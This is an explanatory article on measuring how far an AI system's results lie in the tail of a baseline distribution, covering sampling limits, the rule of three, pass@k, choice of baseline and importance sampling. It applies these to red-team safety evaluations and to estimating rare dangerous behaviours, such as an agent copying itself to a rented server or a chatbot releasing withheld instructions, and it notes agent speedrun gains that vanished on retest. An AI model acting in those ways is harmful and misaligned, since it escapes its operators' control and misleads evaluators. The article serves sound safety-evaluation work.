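# Estimating how far into the tail of a baseline distribution an AI's achievements lie

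## Measuring an achievement in bits, and where plain sampling stops

One way to measure an AI system's achievement is to ask how often a baseline process would do at least as well. The baseline may be a program that acts at random, an earlier model or the human population, and it gives a probability distribution over outcomes. A score ranks those outcomes from worst to best. The tail probability p is the chance that a single draw from the baseline scores at least as high as the achievement, and −log₂ p converts this probability to bits. A result that the baseline would match or beat once in 1,024 draws lies 10 bits beyond the baseline, and one that it would match or beat once in a million draws lies about 20 bits beyond.

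Measuring an achievement in bits can be very hard. We can run the baseline many times and count how often it does as well, but if it almost never does, the count will probably be zero whether the true chance is one in a million or one in a trillion. Engineers have the same difficulty with reliable structures. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) describes it for a bridge in an earthquake and an aircraft in turbulence, where failure is so unlikely that ordinary simulation rarely produces it.

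### Yudkowsky's measure

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed the measure in a September blog post, *Optimization*, to quantify the power of anything that steers the world towards preferred outcomes, whether a mind or natural selection. He restated it in October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. To calculate it, one ranks all possible outcomes by preference, counts those ranked at least as high as the actual outcome, divides that count by the total number of outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal.

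Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the achievement is worth 2 bits. The best outcome would be worth 3 bits, and the worst would be worth 0 because every outcome is at least that good.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post that works through this example, replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if nobody acted. Outcomes then need not be equally likely. If the top two outcomes have a default probability of only 1/64 between them, reaching the second best is worth 6 bits. In general:

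bits beyond baseline = −log₂ p, where p = Pr(score of one baseline draw ≥ score of the achievement)

The formula uses the probability of the whole tail, which includes every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, because the probability of the exact outcome doesn't measure how good it is. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so every sequence would score 30 bits. If sequences are instead ranked by their number of heads, 30 heads still scores 30 bits, but 15 heads scores only 0.8, because more than half of all sequences have at least 15 heads.

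The measure uses the score only to rank outcomes. An outcome slightly better than the next one down gets as many bits as one that is far better, provided the same outcomes rank above it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a shortcoming and tries to bring in utilities, which record how much better one outcome is than another, but finds no satisfactory replacement. Its follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, reports evidence against there being a general theory of optimisation comparable to Shannon's theory of information.

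A reader of Yudkowsky's October post raised a different objection, by analogy with the p-value, which is also a tail area. Suppose any optimiser that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though the baseline does that well only once in 1,024 draws. The objection is sound. Bits beyond baseline measure how surprising a result would be if the baseline had produced it, not the probability that skill produced it. That probability also depends on what a skilled process would have done.

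For some baselines, p can be calculated directly. A typist who strikes 26 letter keys at random produces a given ten-letter word once in about 141 trillion attempts, so the word is worth 47 bits, and no trials are needed to find this out. Against a baseline of literate adults asked to copy the word, the same result is worth almost nothing, which is why the choice of baseline causes disputes. Most interesting baselines have no such formula. Yudkowsky conceded that exact values can't be calculated for most real problems and presented the measure as an ideal to approximate. An older language model has some definite chance of succeeding at a programming task, but the practical way to estimate that chance is to run the model on the task repeatedly.

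### Two uses of the same number

The first use compares an AI's achievement with a separate baseline, such as a random policy, an older model or a person. When a new model solves a problem, we estimate how likely the baseline was to produce an equally good solution. If an older model does so once in 4,096 attempts, the new model's solution lies 12 bits into the older model's tail.

In the second use, the AI is itself the baseline. The achievement is hypothetical, such as an agent copying itself to a rented server or a chatbot giving out instructions that its developer meant it to withhold. The score is either success or failure, so the tail probability is the system's success rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation, which they define as estimating the chance that an input drawn from a stated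 distribution leads a model to an output with some specified property. Their model always gives the same answer to the same input, so only the input is random. An evaluator can instead fix the prompt and let the model sample its answers, which moves the randomness to the model but leaves the estimation problem the same.

A large number of bits is impressive in the first use and reassuring in the second, though how reassuring depends on the number of attempts. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. At 30 bits, a behaviour occurs about once in a billion attempts, so a billion independent attempts have about a 60% chance of producing it at least once. The rate can also change. Wu and Hilton are concerned about inputs that are very rare in training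 but become common once somebody deliberately searches for them, as people who write jailbreak prompts do.

### Plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates p directly as k/n, where n is the number of independent runs of the baseline and k is the number of those runs that do at least as well as the achievement.

Beck and Zuev set out its properties. The estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions of the whole exercise it averages to p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n. What matters for a small probability is the size of the error compared with p, so they divide the standard deviation by p, which gives a relative error of

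√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

when p is small. The product np is the expected number of successes, so accuracy depends on the successes alone, however many failures surround them. An evaluator who expects 100 successes can expect a relative error of about 10%. With four, it is about 50%. Turning the formula round, a relative error of δ takes n = 1/(pδ²) runs. For a one-in-a-million event and a 10% error, that is 100 million runs. If each run occupies an agent for an hour, the runs add up to more than 11,000 years of running time, and each further bit doubles the bill.

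The accuracy of plain sampling does not depend on how many variables the system has or how irregular the set of successful outcomes is. It also requires only the ability to run the baseline, not knowledge of how it works. Wu and Hilton therefore used brute-force sampling, with many more samples, to establish the true probabilities against which they judged more sophisticated methods.

An unbiased estimate can still be unreliable when successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator runs a baseline 1,000 times, and its true p is one in a million. About 99.9% of such experiments produce no successes and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the rest produce one success and give an estimate of 1/1,000, which is a thousand times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but no single estimate is close to the true value. In bits, the true value is about 20, but the evaluator will report either infinity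 or about 10.

The smallest probability that n ordinary samples can measure is therefore roughly 1/n, the sampling resolution. In Wu and Hilton's example, the sample average is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Similarly, the chance of seeing no success in 1,000 runs is 99.9% if the success probability is one in a million, and 99.9999999% if it is one in a trillion. A record of 1,000 failures therefore favours one in a trillion over one in a million by a factor of only 1.001.

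### What zero successes show

A record with no successes still rules out large values of p, the true probability of success. The probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest value that remains plausible at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where α = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975. Specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

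Zero successes in 1,000 runs thus give an upper bound on p of 0.3%. Taking logarithms turns this into a lower bound of 8.4 bits. In general, n failures in a row give a lower bound of log₂ n − 1.6 bits.

| Draws from the baseline (n) | Sampling resolution in bits (log₂ n) | 95% upper bound on p after no successes | Bits beyond baseline, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 3% | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.3% | 8.4 |
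| 1 million | 19.9 | 3 in a million | 18.3 |
| 8 billion | 32.9 | 3 in 8 billion | 31.3 |

The last row is about the number of people alive. An achievement that exactly one living person could equal lies 33 bits into the tail of the human population, which is the most a head count can measure. If nobody alive could equal it, the count is zero. One can then treat the living as a sample from a wider distribution of possible people and claim at least 31.3 bits, but this bound is the same whether the result is slightly or far out of human reach.

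Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests, in which evaluators give a model adversarial prompts and count harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174, which is 7.4 bits. The largest suite in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 prompts, about four times as many, and the same result there lowers the bound to one in 701, or 9.5 bits, a gain of about two bits.

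Kaur also calculates how often a model with a known harm rate would pass such a test with no harmful answers. At a true rate of one in 1,000, the model passes the 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and the 2,100 prompts 12.2% of the time. At one in 10,000, the figures are 94.9% and 81.1%. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence against the rarer rate, because a model with that rate would probably pass anyway.

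These figures assume independent draws, but real test sets often contain families of prompts written from one template. Under Kaur's correction for this, even a correlation of 0.1 within families of ten reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. That lowers the number of bits the test can measure by nearly one.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call an all-zero record a clean sheet. They also observe that it is evidence about single attempts, whereas the risk in deployment comes from a campaign of many. In the simplest case, where attempts are independent and succeed at a constant rate, 1,000 failures are still consistent with a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To hold the risk over 1,000 attempts to 1%, an evaluator would have to show that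 p is below about one in 100,000, which by the rule of three takes some 300,000 runs without a success.

### Errors as ratios, and the direction that does harm

Because the probabilities of interest span many orders of magnitude, the error in an estimate of p should be judged relative to p. An estimate of 0.5001 for a true probability of 0.5 is off by one part in 5,000, which rarely matters. An estimate of one in 10,000 for a true probability of one in a million has about the same absolute error, but it predicts a hundred times too many successes. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that when p is tiny, an estimate of zero counts as a substantial error, even though the absolute difference is small. Wu and Hilton likewise score estimates by their ratio to the truth, because squared error would barely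 penalize confusing 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

A factor of two in the probability p is one bit, however small p is, and a factor of 1,000 is about ten bits. A 10% relative error in p is only 0.14 bits, and most purposes don't require that much precision. At 30 bits, an estimate known to be within two or three bits of the truth would already be useful.

The sign of the error matters as well as its size, and underestimating p does harm in both uses. Suppose an older model would match a new result once in 1,000 attempts, but an evaluator estimates one in a million. The evaluator then credits the new model with an advance of about 20 bits when the true advance is about 10. Or suppose an agent completes a dangerous task once in 100,000 attempts, but the developer estimates one in 100 million. Over a million attempts, the developer expects 0.01 successes when the true expected number is 10.

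Overestimates cause problems too. Parulekar and Liu mention false alarms and misdirected auditing effort, and in the first use an overestimate makes a real advance look smaller than it was. But an alarm usually leads somebody to check, while a reassuring figure for a dangerous task doesn't prompt anyone to.

The rule of three errs on the side of caution because it uses the largest p that the data allow. It therefore probably understates the bits in an achievement and overstates the likelihood of a danger. However improbable the event is, its lower bound on the bits can never exceed log₂ n − 1.6. To support a larger figure, an evaluator has to add something that the failures alone don't provide, such as knowledge of how the baseline produces its outcomes or an assumption about the shape of its tail.

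## Choosing the baseline, the score and the budget

The number of bits for an achievement is defined only after we choose the baseline that makes the attempt, the score that determines which outcomes are at least as good, and the baseline's budget. We have to make these choices before adding any assumption about the tail. Each one can change the answer by far more than sampling error does, sometimes by thousands of bits.

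### One page, several baselines

A typist who strikes 26 letter keys and a space bar at random has a probability of 27⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of producing a particular 3,000-character page, such as one that explains how vaccines work, so the page scores about 14,265 bits. A language model also defines a probability distribution over texts, because it assigns a probability to each next piece of text given what came before. If the model averages one bit per character (a round figure for illustration), the same page scores 3,000 bits. We can't calculate a score for human writers, because nobody knows the probability that a person will write a particular page.

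These figures are for one exact page, but the tail includes every page that is at least as good. Suppose an editor would accept a quarter of the pages that the language model writes on request, and one in fifty of the pages that randomly chosen adults write. An acceptable page then scores 2 bits against the model and 5.6 bits against the adults. Against the typist it still scores more than 12,000 bits, even if the editor would accept 2²⁰⁰⁰ different pages.

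Even these baselines need more detail. Professional science writers given a day might satisfy the editor nine times in ten, so the page would score 0.15 bits. The language model would almost never produce such a page without being asked for one. The description of a model baseline must therefore include the prompt, sampling settings and tools, and that of a human baseline must include training and working conditions.

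A reader of Yudkowsky's October post made a similar point with two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits with all neighbouring bits the same. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits against a baseline of random bits. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so the song scores fewer bits, although it is much harder to write than a loop that prints the same digit. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already seen the short program that solves it. The song becomes the greater achievement if the baseline is programmers rather than random bits.

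### A score chosen afterwards

Almost any result is remarkable in some respect, so an evaluator who picks the criterion after seeing the result will overestimate the number of bits. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the evaluator compares one output from it with the old model's outputs on 64 unrelated measures of quality. The output has a 1/64 chance of showing 6 bits or more on any single measure, but nearly a two-in-three chance of doing so on at least one of them. An evaluator who reports only that measure will claim a 6-bit advance even though the new model is no better.

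If the evaluator chose among m criteria, multiplying p by m corrects for the inflation and lowers the estimate by log₂ m bits. The correction remains valid when the criteria overlap, but it is then larger than necessary. Someone who chose the criterion after seeing the results seldom knows how many others would have served as well, so it is better to fix the score in advance.

Even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, somebody has to decide what the proof must prove. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an AI agent that attempted 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. The answer to one of the others depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one reading, proved it under a second,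 and left it open under a third. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures beforehand and fixed a statement of each in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They took 50 of the statements from an existing library and produced the other 18 themselves. A submission counts only if it proves the exact statement or its negation.

### Attempts, compute and hints

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

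1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ≈ kp, when kp is much less than 1.

Evaluators call this probability pass@k. Multiplying a small p by k removes log₂ k bits, so a result that lies 20 bits beyond a single attempt lies only 10 bits beyond 1,024 attempts. When p is larger, the loss is smaller. At p = 1/4, at least one of four attempts succeeds 68% of the time, so the achievement falls from 2 bits to 0.55, a loss of about 1.45 bits instead of 2. The formula also applies only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but picking the best of 1,024 essays is a separate task.

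The AI and the baseline have to be given the same budget. If a laboratory made 1,000 attempts and announced the one that worked, it should be compared with 1,000 attempts by the baseline. Outsiders often don't know how many attempts were made. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publicise successes without disclosing which problems their systems attempted.

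The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is at least a partial exception. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) found the disproof while running an internal model on a collection of Erdős problems, then measured how often its models succeeded on this one with different amounts of computation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, cites the resulting curve as an example of success probability rising with spending. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that about half of the runs succeed at the largest budget. With that model and budget as the baseline, the disproof scores about one bit, even though the conjecture had stood for nearly 80 years.

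A hint can have the same effect as a larger budget. Understanding AI also reports that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, disproved the conjecture after a mathematician gave it a small hint. If a hint singles out one of 32 approaches that a model would otherwise have tried equally often, it removes up to 5 bits.

Adamczewski and Bloom's results show how little a few attempts can establish about a single problem. They gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the others resolved none. GPT-6 Astra resolved one of the two, a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs, in all six of its attempts, including later ones outside the main test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in its only attempt at that conjecture. One failure is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 95%,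 so it shows only that the result lies at least 0.07 bits beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. The true figure may be far higher, and more attempts by the older model would help to estimate it.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the conjectures, two of them in only one of three attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. Pooling these failures gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the average success rate. For any one of the 56 that it attempted three times, the upper bound is 63%.

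One long attempt with 1,000 times the budget can turn out differently from 1,000 short attempts. In the long attempt, an agent may build on its early work, or it may stay stuck on a bad first idea. METR adds that an agent may choose a different strategy if it knows its budget, just as a person plans a week's work differently from a day's. An evaluator therefore has to state both the baseline's total budget and how it is divided among attempts.

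### Random inputs and random outputs

More attempts also help less than the formula predicts when the tasks differ in difficulty. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, which solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts at each and over 30% with a million. If every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, a million attempts would have solved practically all of them.

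The probability p can average over both the random draw of the input, such as a problem or a user's prompt, and the randomness in how the model samples its answer. For a fixed prompt x, the elicitation probability q(x) is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. The overall p is the average of q(x) over the distribution of prompts.

Suppose p is one in 1,000. Every prompt might have q = 1/1,000, or one prompt in 1,000 might draw the behaviour every time while the rest never do. An evaluator who samples one answer to each of many fresh prompts can't tell these situations apart. If the evaluator instead picks one prompt at random and samples 1,000 answers to it, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 63% in the first situation and still 0.1% in the second. In general, repeating the same prompt k times removes at most log₂ k bits from the average, and fewer the more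 q varies.

For dangerous behaviour the second situation is worse in one respect, because anyone who finds the bad prompt can trigger the behaviour every time. The same distinction applies to people. One person in a million may be able to solve a puzzle reliably, or everybody may have a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt. Both give 20 bits for a single attempt by a random person, but ten more attempts would help that person only if success depends on luck.

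### What each baseline allows

The choice of baseline also determines which estimation methods are available.

| Baseline | Known likelihoods | Restarts from a saved state | Repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Exact for every action | Yes, if the environment is a simulator that can save its state | Practically unlimited |
| Open model, with downloadable weights | Exact for any text after a given prompt | Yes for text; any tools and files need saving too | As many as the computing budget allows |
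| Model behind an interface | Often none, or only for the likeliest next words | Partial: the evaluator can resend a conversation but may not have the hidden reasoning | Subject to price, usage limits and changes of version |
| People | None | No, though another person can take over half-finished work | Few and costly, and people learn from each trial |

Importance sampling requires known likelihoods, and splitting requires restarting the process partway through. An open model allows both, so a frozen older one is an attractive baseline even when people are the more interesting comparison. Knowing the likelihood of each text does not give the tail probability, because that is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that are good enough, and there are usually far too many to list.

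### Objections to the measure

A likelihood ratio makes the complaint about tail areas precise. It is the probability of a result under a skilled process divided by its probability under the baseline. The baseline produces a result worth between 10 and 11 bits once in 2,048 draws. Suppose the skilled process nearly always reaches 100 bits and lands in that range only once in a million attempts. A result in that range is then about 500 times more likely under the baseline, which makes it evidence against skill. It would be about 500 times more likely under skill if the skilled process were weaker and landed there a quarter of the time.

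Whether an evaluator needs a tail probability or the ratio depends on what is in doubt. When a laboratory publishes its model's solution, people usually accept that the model produced it and want to know how rarely the baseline would do as well, which is a tail probability. A teacher who suspects that a student has handed in a model's work is unsure who produced it, and so needs the ratio.

Another objection is that the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three outcomes, equally likely by default, whose values are 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, and another produces the worst or the best with equal probability. The first has the higher expected value (3 against 2) but scores only 0.58 bits, while the second averages 0.79.

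*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to fix this by replacing the share of probability in the tail with a share of expected value, counted upwards from the worst outcome. But adding a catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one with zero probability, can then push the score arbitrarily close to zero. *Optimisation Measures* later proved that only rescaled expected value meets six natural requirements. It also presents researcher Scott Garrabrant's proposal to score an action by the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve an equally good expected value. This score meets all but the sixth requirement, that a distribution's score be the average of its outcomes' scores.

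In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one defender of the ranking argues that numerical values matter only for choosing between gambles. The counterexample does depend on a gamble, and the argument is fair for a finished achievement, whose outcome is known. But readers usually want to know how large an improvement was as well as how rare. If a model cuts a training run from 90 seconds to 89, and the baseline does so once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator should report the one second alongside the 10 bits.

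The objection to the default distribution is harder to answer. One commenter on the same post calls finding this distribution "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the measure reflects this only if someone has already built that difference into the default distribution. The commenter also objects that probabilities describe an observer's knowledge, while an optimiser's power ought to be a fact about the world.

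A reply in that discussion gives the example of a room-tidying robot whose builder believes the room has a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy if left alone. When the robot tidies it, the result is worth 11 bits. This is true even if the builder was certain the robot would succeed, because p is the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot. Instead of imagining this case, one can run a controlled experiment, setting up the same mess twice and putting the robot in only once. An evaluator does this by running an older model on the same task. The baseline is still a choice, but others can inspect it and repeat the experiment. Where nobody can run the control, the objection still holds.

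### Achievements without a repeatable baseline

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that it concerns two quantities computed from an n × n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant, and the proofs show that it is not enough for the permanent. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, and OpenAI's gives a weaker one of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). The two results therefore tie if the score is whether the conjecture has a proof, but Anthropic's ranks higher if the score is the strength of the bound.

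An estimate of how many bits beyond human mathematicians such a proof lies depends on how many attempts had failed. People had failed for almost half a century, which seems to imply a large number of bits, but nobody knows how many serious attempts there were, or even what should count as one. By the rule of three, 300 independent failures would mean that one attempt had at most a 1% chance of success, which is at least 6.6 bits. With 30,000 failures, the chance would be at most 0.01%, or at least 13.3 bits.

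The attempts were not independent either, because mathematicians learn the same techniques, read the same papers and abandon the same approaches. Kaur's correction for related test prompts gives a rough idea of the effect. If the outcomes of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.1, then 300 attempts are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the lower bound falls from 6.6 bits to 1.9. The equivalent number never exceeds ten at that correlation, so even a million failures would support a lower bound of no more than about two bits.

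The unit-distance problem shows how such correlation arises. In OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Noga Alon says he believes everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But according to Scientific American, most experts believed the conjecture and had put more effort into proving it than into disproving it. Failed attempts to prove a false statement are little evidence of how hard it was to disprove. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told OpenAI that he had briefly considered a similar route to a disproof but dropped it because such methods take a long time and often fail. Very few of the many people who thought about the problem may have pursued anything like the successful approach.

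The success probability also changes over time. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two VP ≠ VNP proofs came out about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps. Two successes in one day, after decades with none, are hard to reconcile with a constant p for everyone who tried. They suggest that the new systems had a much better chance than earlier attempts, but we can't infer the earlier chance from them.

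A frozen older model would make a repeatable substitute, which an evaluator can run as often as money allows. If its training data predate the proofs, it can't have memorised them. The result would show how far the achievement lies beyond that model, but not how far it lies beyond mathematicians.

### Measuring in time and money

When people are the baseline, it is often easier to estimate how much effort they need to match a result than how likely they are to match it. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress on a problem. If s_A(x) is the score an agent reaches by spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is the score people reach with the same sum, the expenditure horizon is the largest x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x). Such a point exists because current agents tend to make quick progress and then level off, while people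 keep improving.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then had agents start from an existing record and found horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on the record, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. The Decoder compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort on the contest and notes that METR did not test the newest models.

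To see how METR's other measures relate to this one, suppose an agent achieves a 1.2% improvement for $1,000 and then makes no further progress. If people would need $3,000 to do as well, the expenditure horizon is $3,000, the most the agent can save is $2,000, and people cost three times as much as the agent for a 1.2% improvement. METR's better-known time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours people take, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

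If attempts are independent and each costs c dollars, the expected cost of a success is c/p, or c times 2 to the power of the number of bits. At $1 per attempt, producing a 20-bit achievement from the baseline would cost about $1 million on average, and a 30-bit achievement about $1 billion. A dollar cost is easier to compare with a salary than a number of bits is, but it is no easier to estimate, because it depends on the same p.

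Once agents beat people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. The time horizon fails when agents succeed at nearly every task in the set, because none of the tasks is long enough to make them fail. METR cites a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute had to cap the number of tokens because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. Among measures that compare agents with people, METR expects the ratio of costs at a fixed score to remain useful. An agent that does a $3,000 job for $10 is 300 times cheaper, whether or not people would overtake it at some larger budget. Measures of the agent alone also still work, such as its score for a fixed sum, its cost for a fixed score, or the price of each further 1% improvement.

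The cost ratio still requires a score that people can reach at a known cost. For a faster training run, METR could ask the contributors how long their improvements took. For VP ≠ VNP the human cost is unknown, because no person had proved it, and METR warns that its curves are hard to measure when progress comes in occasional breakthroughs. The remaining options are to measure only the AI system's cost, or to use an older model as the baseline and estimate a probability that may be far too small for plain sampling.

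## How importance sampling works and how it fails

Importance sampling uses the known likelihoods of a baseline such as a random policy or an open language model. The evaluator draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, which succeeds more often, and then weights each success to correct for the change. A few thousand draws from a good proposal can measure a probability of one in a billion, but a bad proposal can produce an estimate that is hundreds of times too low, with no sign of the error in the data.

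### Reweighting the draws

Let P(x) be the baseline's probability of outcome x, Q(x) the proposal's probability of the same outcome, and S the set of outcomes that score at least as high as the achievement. The tail probability p is the sum of P(x) over S. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)], with both sums over x in S

The right-hand sum is an average over draws from the proposal, where each failure counts as zero and each success counts as its importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). To estimate it, the evaluator takes n draws from Q, adds up the weights of the successes and divides by n. This estimate has expected value exactly p, as long as Q gives some probability to every success the baseline could produce. For continuous outcomes, densities replace the probabilities.

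The probability that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row is 1/1,024. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces ten heads in 34.9% of runs. Weighting each of these successes by (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or 0.0028, recovers the fair coin's probability, since 0.349 × 0.0028 is 1/1,024. With a hundred runs, the relative error of the estimate is about 14% using the biased coin and about 320% using the fair one.

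This condition is easy to violate with language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some sampling settings discard all but the most likely tokens at each step. A proposal with such a setting can never produce a success that contains a discarded token, so the estimate omits that success no matter how many draws the evaluator takes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a proposal that can produce any text the target model can.

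### The ideal proposal

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − p²], summed over x in S

so successes that are much rarer under the proposal than under the baseline do the most damage. The variance would be zero if every draw succeeded and every success had the same weight. One distribution achieves this, the baseline conditioned on success:

P*(x) = P(x)/p for x in S, and 0 for every other x

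Every weight is then P(x)/P*(x) = p, and a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because calculating its probabilities requires p. But it shows that a good proposal succeeds often, and that its successes are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the baseline's.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error along these lines. If r is the proposal's success rate, the squared relative error is

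(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² measures how far the mix of successes under the proposal departs from the mix under the baseline. An evaluator can observe r directly. The mismatch is much harder to observe, because it depends most on successes that the proposal seldom produces.

The ideal proposal also gives another meaning to the number of bits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to another distribution R, written D(R‖P), is the average of log₂[R(x)/P(x)] over draws from R. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. From the baseline to the ideal proposal, the ratio P*(x)/P(x) equals 1/p for every success, so the average is simple:

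D(P*‖P) = log₂(1/p) = bits beyond baseline

The bits beyond baseline equal the divergence between the baseline distribution and the same distribution conditioned on success.

### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of draws needed is roughly 2 to the power of D(P*‖Q), the divergence of the ideal proposal P* from the proposal Q in use. (They use natural logarithms and powers of e, which is equivalent.) The estimate is close to p when the number of draws is well above this threshold, and probably far too low when it is well below. The width of the range between these depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies among the baseline's successes.

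If the proposal is the baseline, the formula gives a sample size of 2 to the power of the number of bits, or 1/p, the same as plain sampling. A better proposal reduces the exponent to the remaining divergence. For example, the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair flips is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, or 55.9 bits. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the proposal, the remaining divergence is only 2.4 bits, and 100 draws give a relative error of about 23%. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example, but their printed probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ doesn't agree with the binomial formula, and their required sample of about 10²⁸ draws is far too large.

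*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true value. For nearly all successes typical of the baseline, the success's weight divided by p must be small compared with n. Otherwise a single draw of an ordinary baseline success would overwhelm the rest of the sample. The condition concerns successes typical of the baseline, but the evaluator sees those typical of the proposal.

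### A proposal that works until the event changes

Suppose the baseline is a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and success is any value above 6. The probability of success is 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in a billion, or 29.9 bits.

The proposal is the same bell curve with its centre moved to 6, so half the draws succeed. Each draw x is weighted by the baseline density divided by the proposal density, which is e^(18 − 6x). This weight is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a draw at 6 and 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for a draw at 7. With 10,000 draws, the relative error is 2.6%, or 0.04 bits. Plain sampling would need about 1.5 trillion draws to match that error.

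Most of the remaining error comes from the spread of the weights. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, suggests a proposal whose shape better fits this kind of tail. Each draw is the threshold plus a random amount from an exponential distribution, here with mean 1/6. Every draw lands past the threshold and the weights barely differ, so four draws are enough for the same 2.6% error.

If values below −5 also count as successes, the true p rises to 2.88 × 10⁻⁷ and the bits fall to 21.7. Almost all of that probability comes from the values below −5, because values above 6 are much rarer. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the chance of a standard normal value above 5 as 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and by symmetry the chance of a value below −5 is the same.

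The proposal centred at 6 produces a value below −5 about twice in 10²⁸ draws. A sample of 10,000 will practically never contain one, so the evaluator has the same data as before and gets the same result, 29.9 bits with a standard error of 2.6%. This is 8.2 bits too high, so the estimate of p is about 290 times too low.

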